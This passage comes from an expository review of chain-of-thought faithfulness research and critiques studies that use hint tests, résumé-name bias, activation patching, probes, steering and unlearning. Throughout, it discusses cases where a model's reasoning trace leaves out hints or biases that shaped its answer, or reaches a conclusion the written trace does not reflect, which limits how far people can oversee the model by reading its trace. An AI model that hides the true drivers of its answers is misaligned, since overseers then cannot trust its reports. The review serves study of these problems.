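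The timing of the effect may depend on what the hint contains. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, transplanted 40 silent traces from the same 14B model. For 20 of them, the original prompt had included fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and for the other 20 it had only asserted that the wrong answer was right. They cut each trace every four sentences and sampled 30 answers at each cut. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about 35% of the way through the traces produced with fabricated evidence, and 72% of the way through those produced with a bare assertion.

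This makes sense because false evidence gives the model something to reason from, while an assertion gives it only a conclusion. In the assertion traces, most of the text did little to persuade a model that hadn't seen the hint, so the hint may have acted mainly near the conclusion. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that they had no comparison with ordinary traces, where the model may also settle on its answer late. Silent traces, which leave out the misleading sentence, were also unusual in their data, making up only 2% to 19% of traces from their two open-weight models.

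### Names on a résumé

A candidate's name can act like an unintended hint. Models' hiring decisions can vary with the ethnicity and gender that a name suggests, and their traces almost never mention it. Macar and colleagues studied this by asking Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They kept each résumé the same and changed the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They used eight prompts where the model's decision varied between runs and was "yes" 46% of the time on average.

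For each résumé and name, they generated 500 traces and resampled once from every sentence. They then replaced names and pronouns with neutral words and grouped similar sentences into clusters. A cluster's effect is the average change in the rate of "yes" from just before its sentences to just after them. A single rollout provides almost no information about one sentence, but averaging over many similar sentences gives a usable estimate.

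For all eight résumés, the rate of "yes" rose by between 1.2 and 7.5 percentage points when the model wrote "But the question is whether to interview" or something close to it. Macar and colleagues suggest that this sentence leads the model to apply a lower standard because the decision is only about offering an interview. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the rate by 5.9 points.

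They also report that calling a candidate overqualified encouraged a "no", but the detailed results are mixed. "So maybe he's too senior" lowered the rate by 2.7 points in one résumé, while "So maybe he's overqualified" raised it by 1.0 to 1.3 points in four others. Effects this small could be noise, since even a cluster of 1,000 sentences can have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

Clusters that appeared more often for Black women than for White men tended to raise the rate of "yes". The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.25. Its direction matches the bias earlier research found in these decisions.

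Macar and colleagues then estimated how much of the difference between these two groups passed through the trace. For each résumé, they fitted a regression that predicted the decision from the candidate's group and from which of 16 sentence clusters appeared in the trace. If including the clusters shrinks a gap of 8 points between groups to 2, for example, 75% of the gap counts as mediated. The mediated share averaged 77.5% across the eight résumés, and the mediation was statistically significant in five.

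This is weaker evidence than a transplant because nobody changed a trace. A regression can't distinguish a sentence that causes a decision from one that reports it. Macar and colleagues give the example of "Therefore, the answer is no", which goes with a "no" 99% of the time but has a tiny causal effect because the earlier text has already determined the answer. If one of the 16 clusters contained sentences like this, it could account for most of the gap between groups even if the name had affected the decision directly.

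The percentage is also unstable when the gap is small, because the calculation divides by the gap. With 500 traces per group, the gap has a standard error of about 3 points. A straightforward intervention would be to take the traces written for one candidate, change the name and pronouns, attach the edited traces to the other candidate's prompt and compare the decisions.

### Does leaving out a hint make a trace unfaithful?

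*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that almost a quarter of recent papers using reasoning traces treated them as a way to interpret models, and it challenged that assumption. Zaman and Srivastava replied in December 2025 that much of the case against traces relies too heavily on hint tests, which can misclassify an incomplete trace as unfaithful.

They started with traces that had led to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint. They kept the hint in the prompt, replaced each trace with three dots, and checked whether the answer changed. When black squares marked the suggested option, Llama-3.2-3B changed 58 of 95 answers to school science questions. When the hint was in the question's metadata, Llama-3.3-70B changed only 1 of 659 answers across two tasks. So some of these traces strongly affected the answer, while in other cases the model could reach the hinted answer without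 any trace.

Their next measure, faithful@k, is the probability that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. They sampled 128 traces per question and kept the n that reached the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint,

faithful@k = E[1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n and E is the average over questions. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness comes from tight token limits.

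That conclusion doesn't follow, because the measure increases the number of traces, not their length. Any mention rate above zero will produce a rising curve. On the school science questions, Gemma mentioned the professor hint in 17% of single traces. If the rate were the same for every question, at least one of 16 traces would mention it 95% of the time. For metadata hints, the single-trace rate was 0.4%, which gives only 7% for 16 traces. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steep curve for one hint and the flat curve for another show that the measure can be used to distinguish incompleteness from unfaithfulness, but both curves can be predicted from the single-trace rates.

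Those rates are uncertain. On 100 hand-labelled traces, the model that judged whether a trace acknowledged the hint found only 31% of the real acknowledgements, and only 36% of the acknowledgements it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots test using only traces with no hint-related words, and the overall pattern held.

Their mediation analysis is more persuasive. With the professor hint, silent traces had a mediated effect clearly above zero in all three of the smaller models they tested. The direct effect was larger than the mediated effect for Gemma on two of three tasks, while the mediated effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. Direct effects were generally larger with metadata hints, and mediated effects with black squares. For Qwen3-32B with metadata hints, the mediated effect was negative. Moving its silent traces into a prompt without the hint made the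 hinted answer less likely, so the hint must have pushed the model toward that answer by some route other than the text.

One of their examples shows how a hint can affect a model's answer through the trace without appearing in it. The question was whether a coin could be transported along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model wrote that mercury's high viscosity would hold the coin back, and answered no. With the professor hint, it wrote that mercury has a very low viscosity and would carry the coin, and answered yes. A reader can follow the argument but can't tell why the model changed its claim about viscosity.

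Both traces also end by stating the answer. If those statements stayed in the traces that Zaman and Srivastava swapped, part of the mediated effect may come from the model copying the stated answer, which would also happen if the trace were a rationalisation. Transplant resampling can avoid this by cutting the trace before it states an answer.

The mediation results support the claim that a silent trace can still affect the answer. The strongest reply is that it may carry only part of the hint's influence. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, require a faithful trace to be complete, which they define as

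I(P; A | C) ≈ 0,

where P is the prompt, C the trace and A the answer. In words, once the trace is known, the prompt should provide almost no further information about the answer. A trace can meet this condition without mentioning the hint, as long as all of the hint's influence passes through it. But the direct effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured mean that many of their silent traces fail it. These traces are incomplete in a way that matters, because the missing influence helped to determine the answer.

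The omission can be a problem for someone using traces to oversee a model even when the whole influence is mediated, since the reader of the mercury trace never learns about the professor. Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests are useful for measuring what models report. It is less clear how far the results extend to harder tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that traces may contain enough information for monitoring even if they leave some influences out. It suggests treating a trace as a scratchpad that helps a model with tasks needing memory or planning. A model can copy a hinted answer without that help, so its omission of an easy hint is weak evidence about what it would leave out when it needs the trace to solve the task.

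## Intervening on attention and activations

An edit to a reasoning trace becomes part of the model's input, so the model's answer may partly reflect how it handles a contradiction between the edited text and the prompt. Text edits also cannot show where in the network the model extracts the information in a sentence. Some researchers therefore keep the text fixed and change the model's computation. They block attention to a sentence, or they use activation patching, which replaces the activations at chosen positions and layers with those from another run.

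### Blocking attention to a sentence

Each layer of a model collects information from earlier tokens through several attention heads. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes in more information from tokens with larger weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model Bogdan and colleagues used for resampling, has 48 layers with 40 heads each, or 1,920 heads in total.

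In another experiment on the same 20 traces, they stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. They calculated the KL divergence between the model's predictions for each later token with and without the block, then averaged the logarithms of these divergences within each later sentence to get a score for every pair of sentences.

The text between the two sentences stays fixed, so the score leaves out any effect the first sentence has on the second by changing that text. Resampling includes such effects. Blocking attention shows a link between a plan and a later check only if the model still uses the plan's own tokens when it predicts the check.

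In the trace about the base-16 number, blocking attention revealed a link from sentence 12 to sentence 66. Sentence 12 proposes checking for leading zeros, and sentence 66 identifies them as the cause of the discrepancy between 20 bits and 19. The model seems to have returned to the idea 54 sentences later, even though sentence 12 had not raised the accuracy of the rollouts.

The two methods agree only modestly. The rank correlation between their scores averaged 0.20 and was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. For sentences fewer than five apart, it averaged 0.34. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because the methods measure partly different effects and the resampling scores are noisy. But at a correlation of 0.20, one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, too little to validate the score for any particular pair of sentences.

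Blocking attention to a sentence needed some validation as a method because it creates an unnatural input. In training, the model could always attend to every sentence before the current one. When one is blocked, the model's predictions may change because the input is unfamiliar, even if the model didn't need that sentence. The method also assumes that changes in next-token probabilities reflect changes in a sentence's meaning, when they might reflect only its phrasing.

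### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues also looked at where attention normally goes. For each head, they averaged the attention that each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads spread their attention fairly evenly, while others concentrated on a few sentences. They measured this concentration with kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far above the rest, and called the heads with the highest kurtosis "receiver heads".

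The same heads tended to score high on different problems (a correlation of 0.67 between the two halves of the data). The top 16 heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads had somewhat larger effects on later sentences in the resampling data (a correlation of 0.22).

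Attention weights don't establish that a sentence affected anything, so the researchers also removed attention heads and had the model attempt 32 mathematics problems, 16 times each. Its accuracy with no heads removed was 64.1%. Removing 256 receiver heads lowered it to 48.8%, and removing 256 other heads from the same layers lowered it to 52.7%, but the difference between these two results could be due to chance. With 512 heads removed, accuracy was 27.7% for receiver heads and 37.3% for the others.

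Removing 512 receiver heads gives only weak evidence that the sentences they favour matter, because it disables more than a quarter of the model's attention heads and everything they do, including any reading of the prompt. A sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it gets. Receiver heads are better suited to finding, with little compute, candidate sentences that an experimenter can then test by resampling.

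### Patching a step towards a predicted answer

If activation patching only lowers accuracy, the cause may be general damage to the computation. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, avoided this ambiguity by designing patches that should produce one particular wrong answer. Their prompts list facts about entities with made-up names, so a model can't know the answers from training. The following example uses their format with new names:

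- The guardian of Zorf is Plimo.
- The rival of Plimo is Morv.
- The rival of Tesk is Vandle.

The question asks for the rival of Zorf's guardian. The model writes "Step 1: Plimo", then "Step 2: Morv", and answers Morv. In a second version of the prompt, Zorf's guardian is Tesk, so the model writes "Step 1: Tesk" and answers Vandle.

The experimenter saves the activations at "Tesk" from one layer of the second run, then substitutes them for the activations at "Plimo" in the same layer of the first run, and the model continues from there. The prompt and the trace still contain "Plimo". If the model now answers "Vandle", it has almost certainly used the patched activations to look up the next fact. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane count a step as load-bearing only if the answer changes to the predicted one.

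The test used chains of two to six facts, with 50 questions for each length. The results here are for Qwen3-4B, which answered 224 of the 250 questions correctly in the required format.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Predicted answer given |
|---|---|
| **Patch the stated step, layer 4** | 78.3% |
| **Patch the stated step, layer 8** | 76.9% |
| **Patch a random position instead, layer 8** | 11.3% |
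| **Patch the underlying fact in the prompt** | 83% |
| **Patch after the answer** | 0% |
| **Edit the name in the text** | 88.2% |

The random-position control inserts the same foreign activations elsewhere, so the difference of about 66 points shows that the location matters. Patching the fact in the prompt and letting the model regenerate its whole trace estimates the highest rate the method could achieve. The rate for the stated steps was 76.9%, about 93% of that 83% ceiling. The paper reports 96%, which does not match its printed rates.

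In another control, the researchers patched in a name that came from another question and did not appear in the prompt. The model answered with that name in only 1% to 15% of cases, so it was not repeating just any name it received. Some of the successful patches may still reflect copying. At the last step of a chain, the stated name is the answer, and the model only has to repeat it. The 224 runs contain at most 724 earlier steps, so at least 127 of the 851 patches were at a last step. Separate results for earlier steps would give a cleaner estimate of how often the model reasons from what it wrote.

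The effect was strongest in the early and middle layers and disappeared by layer 20 of 36, apparently because the relevant information from the step had already reached later tokens by that depth. Patches in the first few layers are harder to interpret because the activations there mostly encode which token is present, so replacing them is close to editing the text. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore use layer 8 for their main result.

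### Does editing the text overstate dependence?

For matched steps, editing the text produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching did. In 111 cases only the text edit worked, and in 14 only the patch did. The gap was 20.2 points for chains of two facts and 6.6 for chains of six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how often the answer depends on a step, since the model may be rereading a transcript that the edit made inconsistent.

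But a model that rereads the changed name and reasons from it depends on the trace. The gap could equally arise because patching understates dependence. A text edit changes the activations at every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original ones in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to "Plimo". Some names also differ in length, so the patch covers only part of the longer one. Even the patch to the underlying fact succeeded less often than the text edit, which suggests that incomplete patches explain some of the gap.

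For the same reason, a patch that fails to change the answer doesn't prove that the model bypassed the step. The model may have bypassed the trace by looking the fact up again in the prompt, or it may still have used the trace by reading the old name from a lower layer. Patching several layers at once would help distinguish these cases.

Qwen3-1.7B gave the predicted answer in 54.8% of cases overall. Its rate fell from 68.4% on chains of two facts to 29.7% on chains of six, while the larger model stayed between 75% and 79%. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take the drop to mean that the smaller model's steps become narration as problems get harder.

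A simpler possibility is that a weak model uses the patched step and then makes a mistake. After a patch to the first of six steps, the model has to make five more lookups correctly to reach the predicted answer. The text-editing results support this explanation. At each length, the smaller model's rate under text editing was only 9 to 19 points higher than under patching, so it must have fallen from at least 77% to at most 49% across those lengths, even though the model could see the edited name. Checking the step right after the patch, before later errors can accumulate, would show whether the model had used the patch.

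### The CoT Mediation Index

*Bypassing the Rationale* uses patching to measure loss, and it finds no dependence at all in Qwen3-4B. Its measure, the CoT Mediation Index, compares two patches at each layer. The first replaces the activations at the trace's tokens with activations from a prompt that has no trace. The second does the same at an equal number of random positions outside the trace. If d_trace and d_control are the resulting falls in the log-probability of a reference answer, with any rise counted as zero, then

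index = max(0, d_trace − d_control) / (d_trace + d_control).

Falls of 0.6 and 0.2 give an index of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and so do falls of 0.006 and 0.002, so the index measures how specific the effect is to the trace, not how large it is. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, the paper sets the index to zero when the two falls add up to less than 0.0001, and keeps the denominator at or above 0.001.

The index, averaged over layers and questions, was 0.123 for the highest-scoring model, a 32-layer Phi model, and 0.0000 for Qwen3-4B. The two studies of Qwen3-4B differ in almost every way.

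| | Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane | *Bypassing the Rationale* |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | chains of invented facts | yes-or-no general knowledge questions |
| **Source of the trace** | the model | the dataset |
| **Replacement activations** | the same step with another name | the same token positions in a prompt without a trace |
| **Control** | the same activations at a random position | random positions outside the trace |
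| **Layers** | one responsive layer | average over all 36 |
| **Outcome** | the answer after the model continues | log-probability of a reference answer |

The difference in tasks explains some of the contrast. A model may already know the answer to a general knowledge question, but the chains of invented facts require it to combine information it has just read. The choice of layers also matters. Patches in nearly half the layers had no effect in Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's results, so averaging over the whole network would have greatly reduced their rate. *Bypassing the Rationale* warns that a model can read the trace in early layers and move the information elsewhere, so that patching the trace's positions in later layers has no effect. It therefore treats a low index as possible evidence of a bypass, not proof.

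The source of the replacement activations is a more serious problem. The prompt without a trace is much shorter, with only the words "Final answer" and the answer itself after the question. If the patch copies activations from the same token positions, the first few tokens of the trace receive activations from this final-answer text, which could make the correct answer more likely. Most tokens in the trace have no matching position in the shorter prompt, and the paper does not explain how the code handled them.

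The control is also faulty. Both prompts begin with the same question, and a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. The activations over the question are therefore identical in the two runs, so swapping them changes nothing.

These profiles come from the first 20 questions in the dataset file. In the summary table, the rows for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, including the active layers, which suggests a copying error. The paper also reports a "near-total bypass" on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but those prompts contained no reasoning to bypass, only the phrase "Let's think step by step."

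DialoGPT-large, an older conversational model, scored from 0 to 0.87 on 20 school mathematics problems, with zero on 5 of them. Those traces also came from the dataset. The index is therefore not good evidence that Qwen3-4B ignores reasoning it has written itself.

### Moving one token's activations into a direct answer

Patching can also test whether activations from a trace are enough to produce the right answer without the trace. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answer 1,319 GSM8K problems twice, once with a trace and once with an instruction to give only the final number. They took the activations at one trace token in one layer, put them at the last position of the direct-answer prompt in the same layer, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every trace token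 and about half the layers.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy with a trace** | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| **Accuracy without a trace** | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| **Problems that at least one patch solved** | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because each problem received many patches. For Llama, the published success rates imply roughly 2,500 patches per problem. If each patch had an independent 1 in 500 chance of success, at least one would succeed on 99.3% of problems. The success rate per patch is more informative. For Llama, it was 33.6% for tokens in the first quarter of the trace and 22.0% for tokens in the last quarter.

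Early tokens worked better, which is odd because the model had usually not done the arithmetic yet when it wrote them. This may be because patched models often wrote out their reasoning after the patch, even though they were prompted not to show any steps. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave just a final answer, which is barely above its normal accuracy without a trace.

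Many patches may therefore have worked by making the model start reasoning, without transferring any of the solution between runs. One problem asks how long bamboo that is 20 feet tall and grows 30 inches a day will take to reach 600 inches. Llama's original trace ignored the current height and gave 20 days. After a patch from the word "find" in that trace, the model wrote new reasoning in which it converted 20 feet to 240 inches, subtracted that from 600, divided the remaining 360 by 30 and correctly answered 12.

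Mehrafarin and colleagues argue that the activations do hold information about the solution. As a control, they replaced patches that had worked with random vectors of the same length, and the model still gave the right answer in only 20.7% of cases. This shows that the content of the patch matters, but that content could be a cue to start reasoning rather than information about the solution. A better control would use activations from the trace of a different problem. If those patches worked just as well, the model would have needed only the cue.

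They also found that patches from verbs and the names of things worked more often than patches from numbers, which tended to produce short, wrong answers. But results for single tokens can be erratic. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) patched the outputs of attention heads at every token of a trace, then averaged the results by part of speech because the individual ones were too noisy.

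The experiment is limited in two ways as evidence about whether information reaches the answer without passing through the written text. It shows what activations can do when the experimenter patches them into a run, but the model might not use them that way when it answers normally. And where the patch led the model to write new working, the correct answer may have depended on that working.

### Answers that a probe can read before the trace begins

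An answer that exists before the model writes its reasoning would be a clearer sign that the model can bypass the reasoning text. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such answers in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sports statement is plausible.

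They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Let's think step by step". Using 500 examples per task, they averaged the activations separately for runs that ended in "yes" and runs that ended in "no", then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction, w, in activation space. They predicted the answer in a new run by checking how closely its activations pointed along w. Boppana and colleagues' probes had similarly predicted a reasoning model's answers before its trace began.

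The table gives the range across the five models. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The last two columns come from a separate test on 50 correct answers per model and task, in which the researchers replaced the trace with three dots or with a similar trace that implied the wrong answer.

| Task | Probe score before the trace | Answers changed by removing the trace | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
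|---|---|---|---|
| **Anachronisms** | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| **Social acceptability** | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| **Sports** | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| **Logical deduction** | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The anachronism results show why the trace can still matter when a model forms its answer early. The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, and the models rarely needed the trace, yet a misleading trace changed most of their answers. Cox and colleagues describe these answers as formed early but able to be overridden. In an ordinary run, the trace would usually agree with the early answer, so both would lead to the same final answer.

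The probe's success also leaves open whether the model uses what the probe detects. To test this, Cox and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of w to the activations at one layer for every token after the prompt:

x → x + αw,

where a positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". In every combination of model and task, this changed more answers than pushing equally hard in a random direction at right angles to w. The random pushes also changed answers, levelling off near 50%, as they would if the model had been reduced to guessing between two options.

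Steering often changed the trace along with the answer. One model was asked whether a sentence in which Lionel Messi shoots a free throw was plausible. It normally answered no, but when steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. The false claim supports the new answer, so steering could have changed the answer by changing the trace.

In other cases the trace stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues see these cases as evidence that the effect can bypass the written reasoning. But they acknowledge that they also steered the tokens of the final answer, so the steering may have changed the choice between "(A)" and "(B)" directly, without editing any earlier decision.

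Stopping the steering just before the answer would remove this ambiguity. A more direct test of early commitment would steer only at the last token of the prompt, where the probe detected the answer.

Incoherent traces are a further difficulty. A language model judged whether each steered trace contained false premises and whether its conclusion followed. In a random sample of 200 judgements, 54% of the traces had both faults, 24% had false premises that supported the conclusion, and 20% had true premises that did not support it. When the model judged the same traces again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time. The cases that best support a bypass are therefore a minority, and steering had visibly damaged the reasoning in many of the others.

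The results did not hold for GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model tested. Its probe scores were considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where they still exceeded 0.9, and steering had almost no effect even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models rely more on the trace itself. That is plausible, but a failed intervention is weak evidence for it, because information that a probe can detect may be hard to change by any simple method. Yuan and colleagues had this difficulty when they tried to fix the errors that their probe had detected.

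### Removing features that both routes share

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal state when it answers directly with its state when it answers after a reasoning trace. The comparison uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

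For each question, they recorded the features active at the answer position in a run without a trace and in a run with one. They then subtracted the features common to both from the run without a trace. Their measure is the fall in the probability of the answer ŷ,

Δp = P(ŷ | r) − P(ŷ | r′),

where r is the original activations and r′ is what remains after the subtraction. A value of 0.4 means that the probability dropped by 40 percentage points. These are the averages over layers for the five models they tested.

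| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | LogiQA (logic) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B** | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| **Gemma-2-2B** | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The shared features matter for the direct answer. Removing the same number of features that were active only in the direct run had almost no effect. When Wang and colleagues kept only the shared features, the answer's probability recovered fully on average, compared with 45% of the way for random sets of the same size.

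They interpret a high Δp as a sign of a faithful trace. But the main test removes features from a run that has no trace, so it shows that the runs with and without a trace reach similar internal states before giving the same answer, not that the answer depends on the trace. They analysed only questions on which the two answers agreed, so some overlap was likely from the outset.

The pattern across tasks is also evidence against treating Δp as a measure of dependence on the text. Δp is highest on ARC-Easy, where Lanham and colleagues' truncation test had found the least dependence, and lowest on GSM8K, where models of this size usually fail without a reasoning trace. Part of this difference may arise because a probability can't fall by more than its starting value, and a model may give a low probability to a direct answer to a mathematics problem. Even so, a high Δp is consistent with a model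 that could have answered using the same internal computation without writing anything.

Wang and colleagues repeated the removal in the run with a trace and found similarly large effects. But those features are at the answer position, where information from the trace and the prompt has already combined, so removing them disrupts the answer whether the information came from the trace or the prompt.

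They also checked whether the features merely represented the answer letter. They fed each letter to the model by itself, noted which features were active, and excluded those from the removal. The effect hardly changed. This rules out features that represent a letter the model has just read as the explanation, but the model may use different features when it is about to write "B".

Some of the important shared features did not correspond to anything in the words of the trace. In a question about Chinese folk art, one of these features had the automatic description "Chinese-to-English translations". A trace about folk art has no obvious reason to mention translation, so the omission is weak evidence of unfaithfulness. But it does show that reading the trace would not reveal everything that supported the answer.

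Tokens that contain no words can also influence the output. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) asked models whether the author of a text was in the wrong, under two versions of the prompt, and swapped activations between the runs. It patched the question tokens in both models, along with spaces, tabs and line breaks in Gemma-4-E4B and line breaks and punctuation in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. These patches moved the output towards the other version 2.3 to 8.1 times as far as patches to the same number of random tokens. The whitespace tokens had the larger effect in Gemma, while the question tokens did in the DeepSeek model.

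The targeted tokens had already scored high on a measure of influence, so random tokens are an easy baseline to beat. A line break may also hold a summary of the sentence before it, in which case its influence still comes from that sentence's words. An experimenter could test this by using the same response text in both runs and changing only the prompt. Any difference at the line breaks would then have to come from the prompt through attention, not from the text of the trace.

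## Changing the weights: unlearning a step and training for dependence

Patching changes a model's activations for a single run but not its weights. Changing the weights can test whether a model uses a fact that it could still recall after the fact is deleted from its trace. Suppose a trace includes the sentence "Rest is good for health" and goes on to recommend a spa trip. If an experimenter deletes the sentence and the answer stays the same, the model may not have needed the fact, or it may have recalled it from its weights. The experimenter can separate these cases with unlearning, which is training that makes a model less likely to produce particular information. If the answer changes after the model unlearns the fact, the sentence probably stated something the model used.

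Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) tested individual steps in this way in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They were looking for parametric faithfulness, their term for when the knowledge stated in a trace is also the knowledge in the model's parameters that produces its answer.

### Unlearning one step at a time

Four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters wrote traces for about 230 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets. The researchers split each trace into sentences, usually six to nine of them, and unlearned each sentence separately, starting from the original model every time. They trained for five rounds and changed only one weight matrix per layer, in a part of the network that earlier work had linked to stored facts. The training minimises

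loss = (2/β) · ln(1 + ρ^β) + D,

where ρ is the probability of the step under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and β is 0.1. D is the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on four steps from other traces. The loss therefore falls as the step becomes less likely, and rises if the model changes its predictions on unrelated text.

One question was whether the rapper Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Llama-3-8B's trace began with the statement that a skilled rapper isn't necessarily good at maths. For a comparison test that edits the text, another model rewrote this sentence to call Eminem a talented mathematician. Unlearning instead lowers the probability of the sentence's content words, such as "skilled", "rapper" and "math". Words like "but" and "that" are exempt, because in early trials the models lost the ability to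 write reasoning at all. The original and altered models then both answer the question without writing a trace.

On one OpenBookQA question (a school science dataset), a single round of unlearning moved all the probability from Llama-3-8B's original answer to two other options. The altered model's new trace contained arguments against the original answer.

Tutek and colleagues checked that the unlearning had worked and had not damaged the model more broadly. The probability of the target step fell by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and dataset. On 20 other questions from the same dataset, about 95% or more of the answers stayed the same, and accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 percentage points.

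They count a trace as faithful if unlearning at least one of its steps changes the answer. They also give each step a softer score, which is how much unlearning it lowers the probability of the original answer. The table gives the percentage of traces that counted as faithful, followed by the percentage in which inserting a mistake into the text changed the answer.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenBookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
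|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 40 / 16 | 44 / 18 | 29 / 30 | 31 / 32 |
| **Llama-3.2-3B** | 64 / 31 | 69 / 46 | 65 / 65 | 71 / 48 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 40 / 32 | 60 / 36 | 45 / 37 | 48 / 30 |
| **Phi-3-mini** | 39 / 28 | 46 / 38 | 54 / 52 | 22 / 50 |

Unlearning changed more answers than text edits did in 12 of the 16 cases, and the researchers suggest that text edits may underestimate faithfulness. But when the researchers inserted a mistake, they appear to have left the later steps of the trace in place, and those steps often state the answer.

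The two tests also measure different things. Tutek and colleagues used only questions that a model answered the same way with and without a trace, because otherwise they couldn't assume that both answers came from the same reasoning. The model could therefore answer them all without a trace. A high score means the trace includes knowledge the model uses, which is evidence of faithfulness, but the answer may still not depend on the written text.

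### When the answer changes

Unlearning can change an answer by damaging something other than the target step. For Llama-3.2-3B on OpenBookQA, unlearning a step changed 3.9% of the answers to unrelated questions. If each of the eight steps in a trace had an independent 3.9% chance of changing the answer this way, 27% of traces would pass the strict test by accident. The true figure is probably lower, since accidental changes tend to affect the same few uncertain questions. The rate per step is more reassuring, because unlearning a step changed the answer to its own question 29.8% of the time, compared with 3.9% for unrelated questions.

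The result also depends on how strongly the experimenter trains. These figures are for Llama-3.2-3B on 30 StrategyQA questions, at four learning rates.

| Fall in the step's probability | Unrelated answers unchanged | Traces counted as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| **8%** | 99.9% | 23% |
| **35%** | 96.7% | 70% |
| **56%** | 87.7% | 83% |
| **73%** | 66.3% | 97% |

Across models and datasets, stronger unlearning was correlated with more changed answers, at about 0.93. Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. But general damage to the model would produce the same correlation, and the middle column shows that damage growing. They chose the strongest setting that kept about 95% of unrelated answers unchanged, which is sensible, but the percentage of traces counted as faithful depends partly on that choice.

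Unrelated questions are also a lenient check, because unlearning does the most damage on related topics. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, tested eight unlearning methods, and all of them lowered accuracy most on topics near the target and less on more distant ones. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025), unlearning that Paris is the capital of France also unlearned that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as strongly, judging by the similarity of the weight changes. A step might therefore pass the test because the model used a neighbouring fact that isn't in the trace. Unlearning a true statement that is on the same topic but not in the trace would show how often this happens.

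The altered models' new traces are also inconclusive. A language model classified 67% to 94% of them as supporting a different answer from the original trace. But the researchers had selected cases where the model's answer had changed both with and without a trace, so most of the new traces were bound to support a different answer.

Fifteen graduate students rated how well 100 steps supported the model's answer, and their ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with the softer unlearning score. The correlation rose to 0.27 after the researchers dropped steps whose unlearning had made the original answer more likely. Only one person rated each step, so noise in the ratings may have weakened the correlation.

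### When the answer stays the same

Tutek and colleagues give three possible reasons for an unchanged answer. The unlearning may not have removed what it targeted, the model may have had another valid way to reach the answer, or the trace may have been unfaithful. They therefore treat their percentages as a lower bound on faithfulness, provided the changes they did see came from the intended unlearning.

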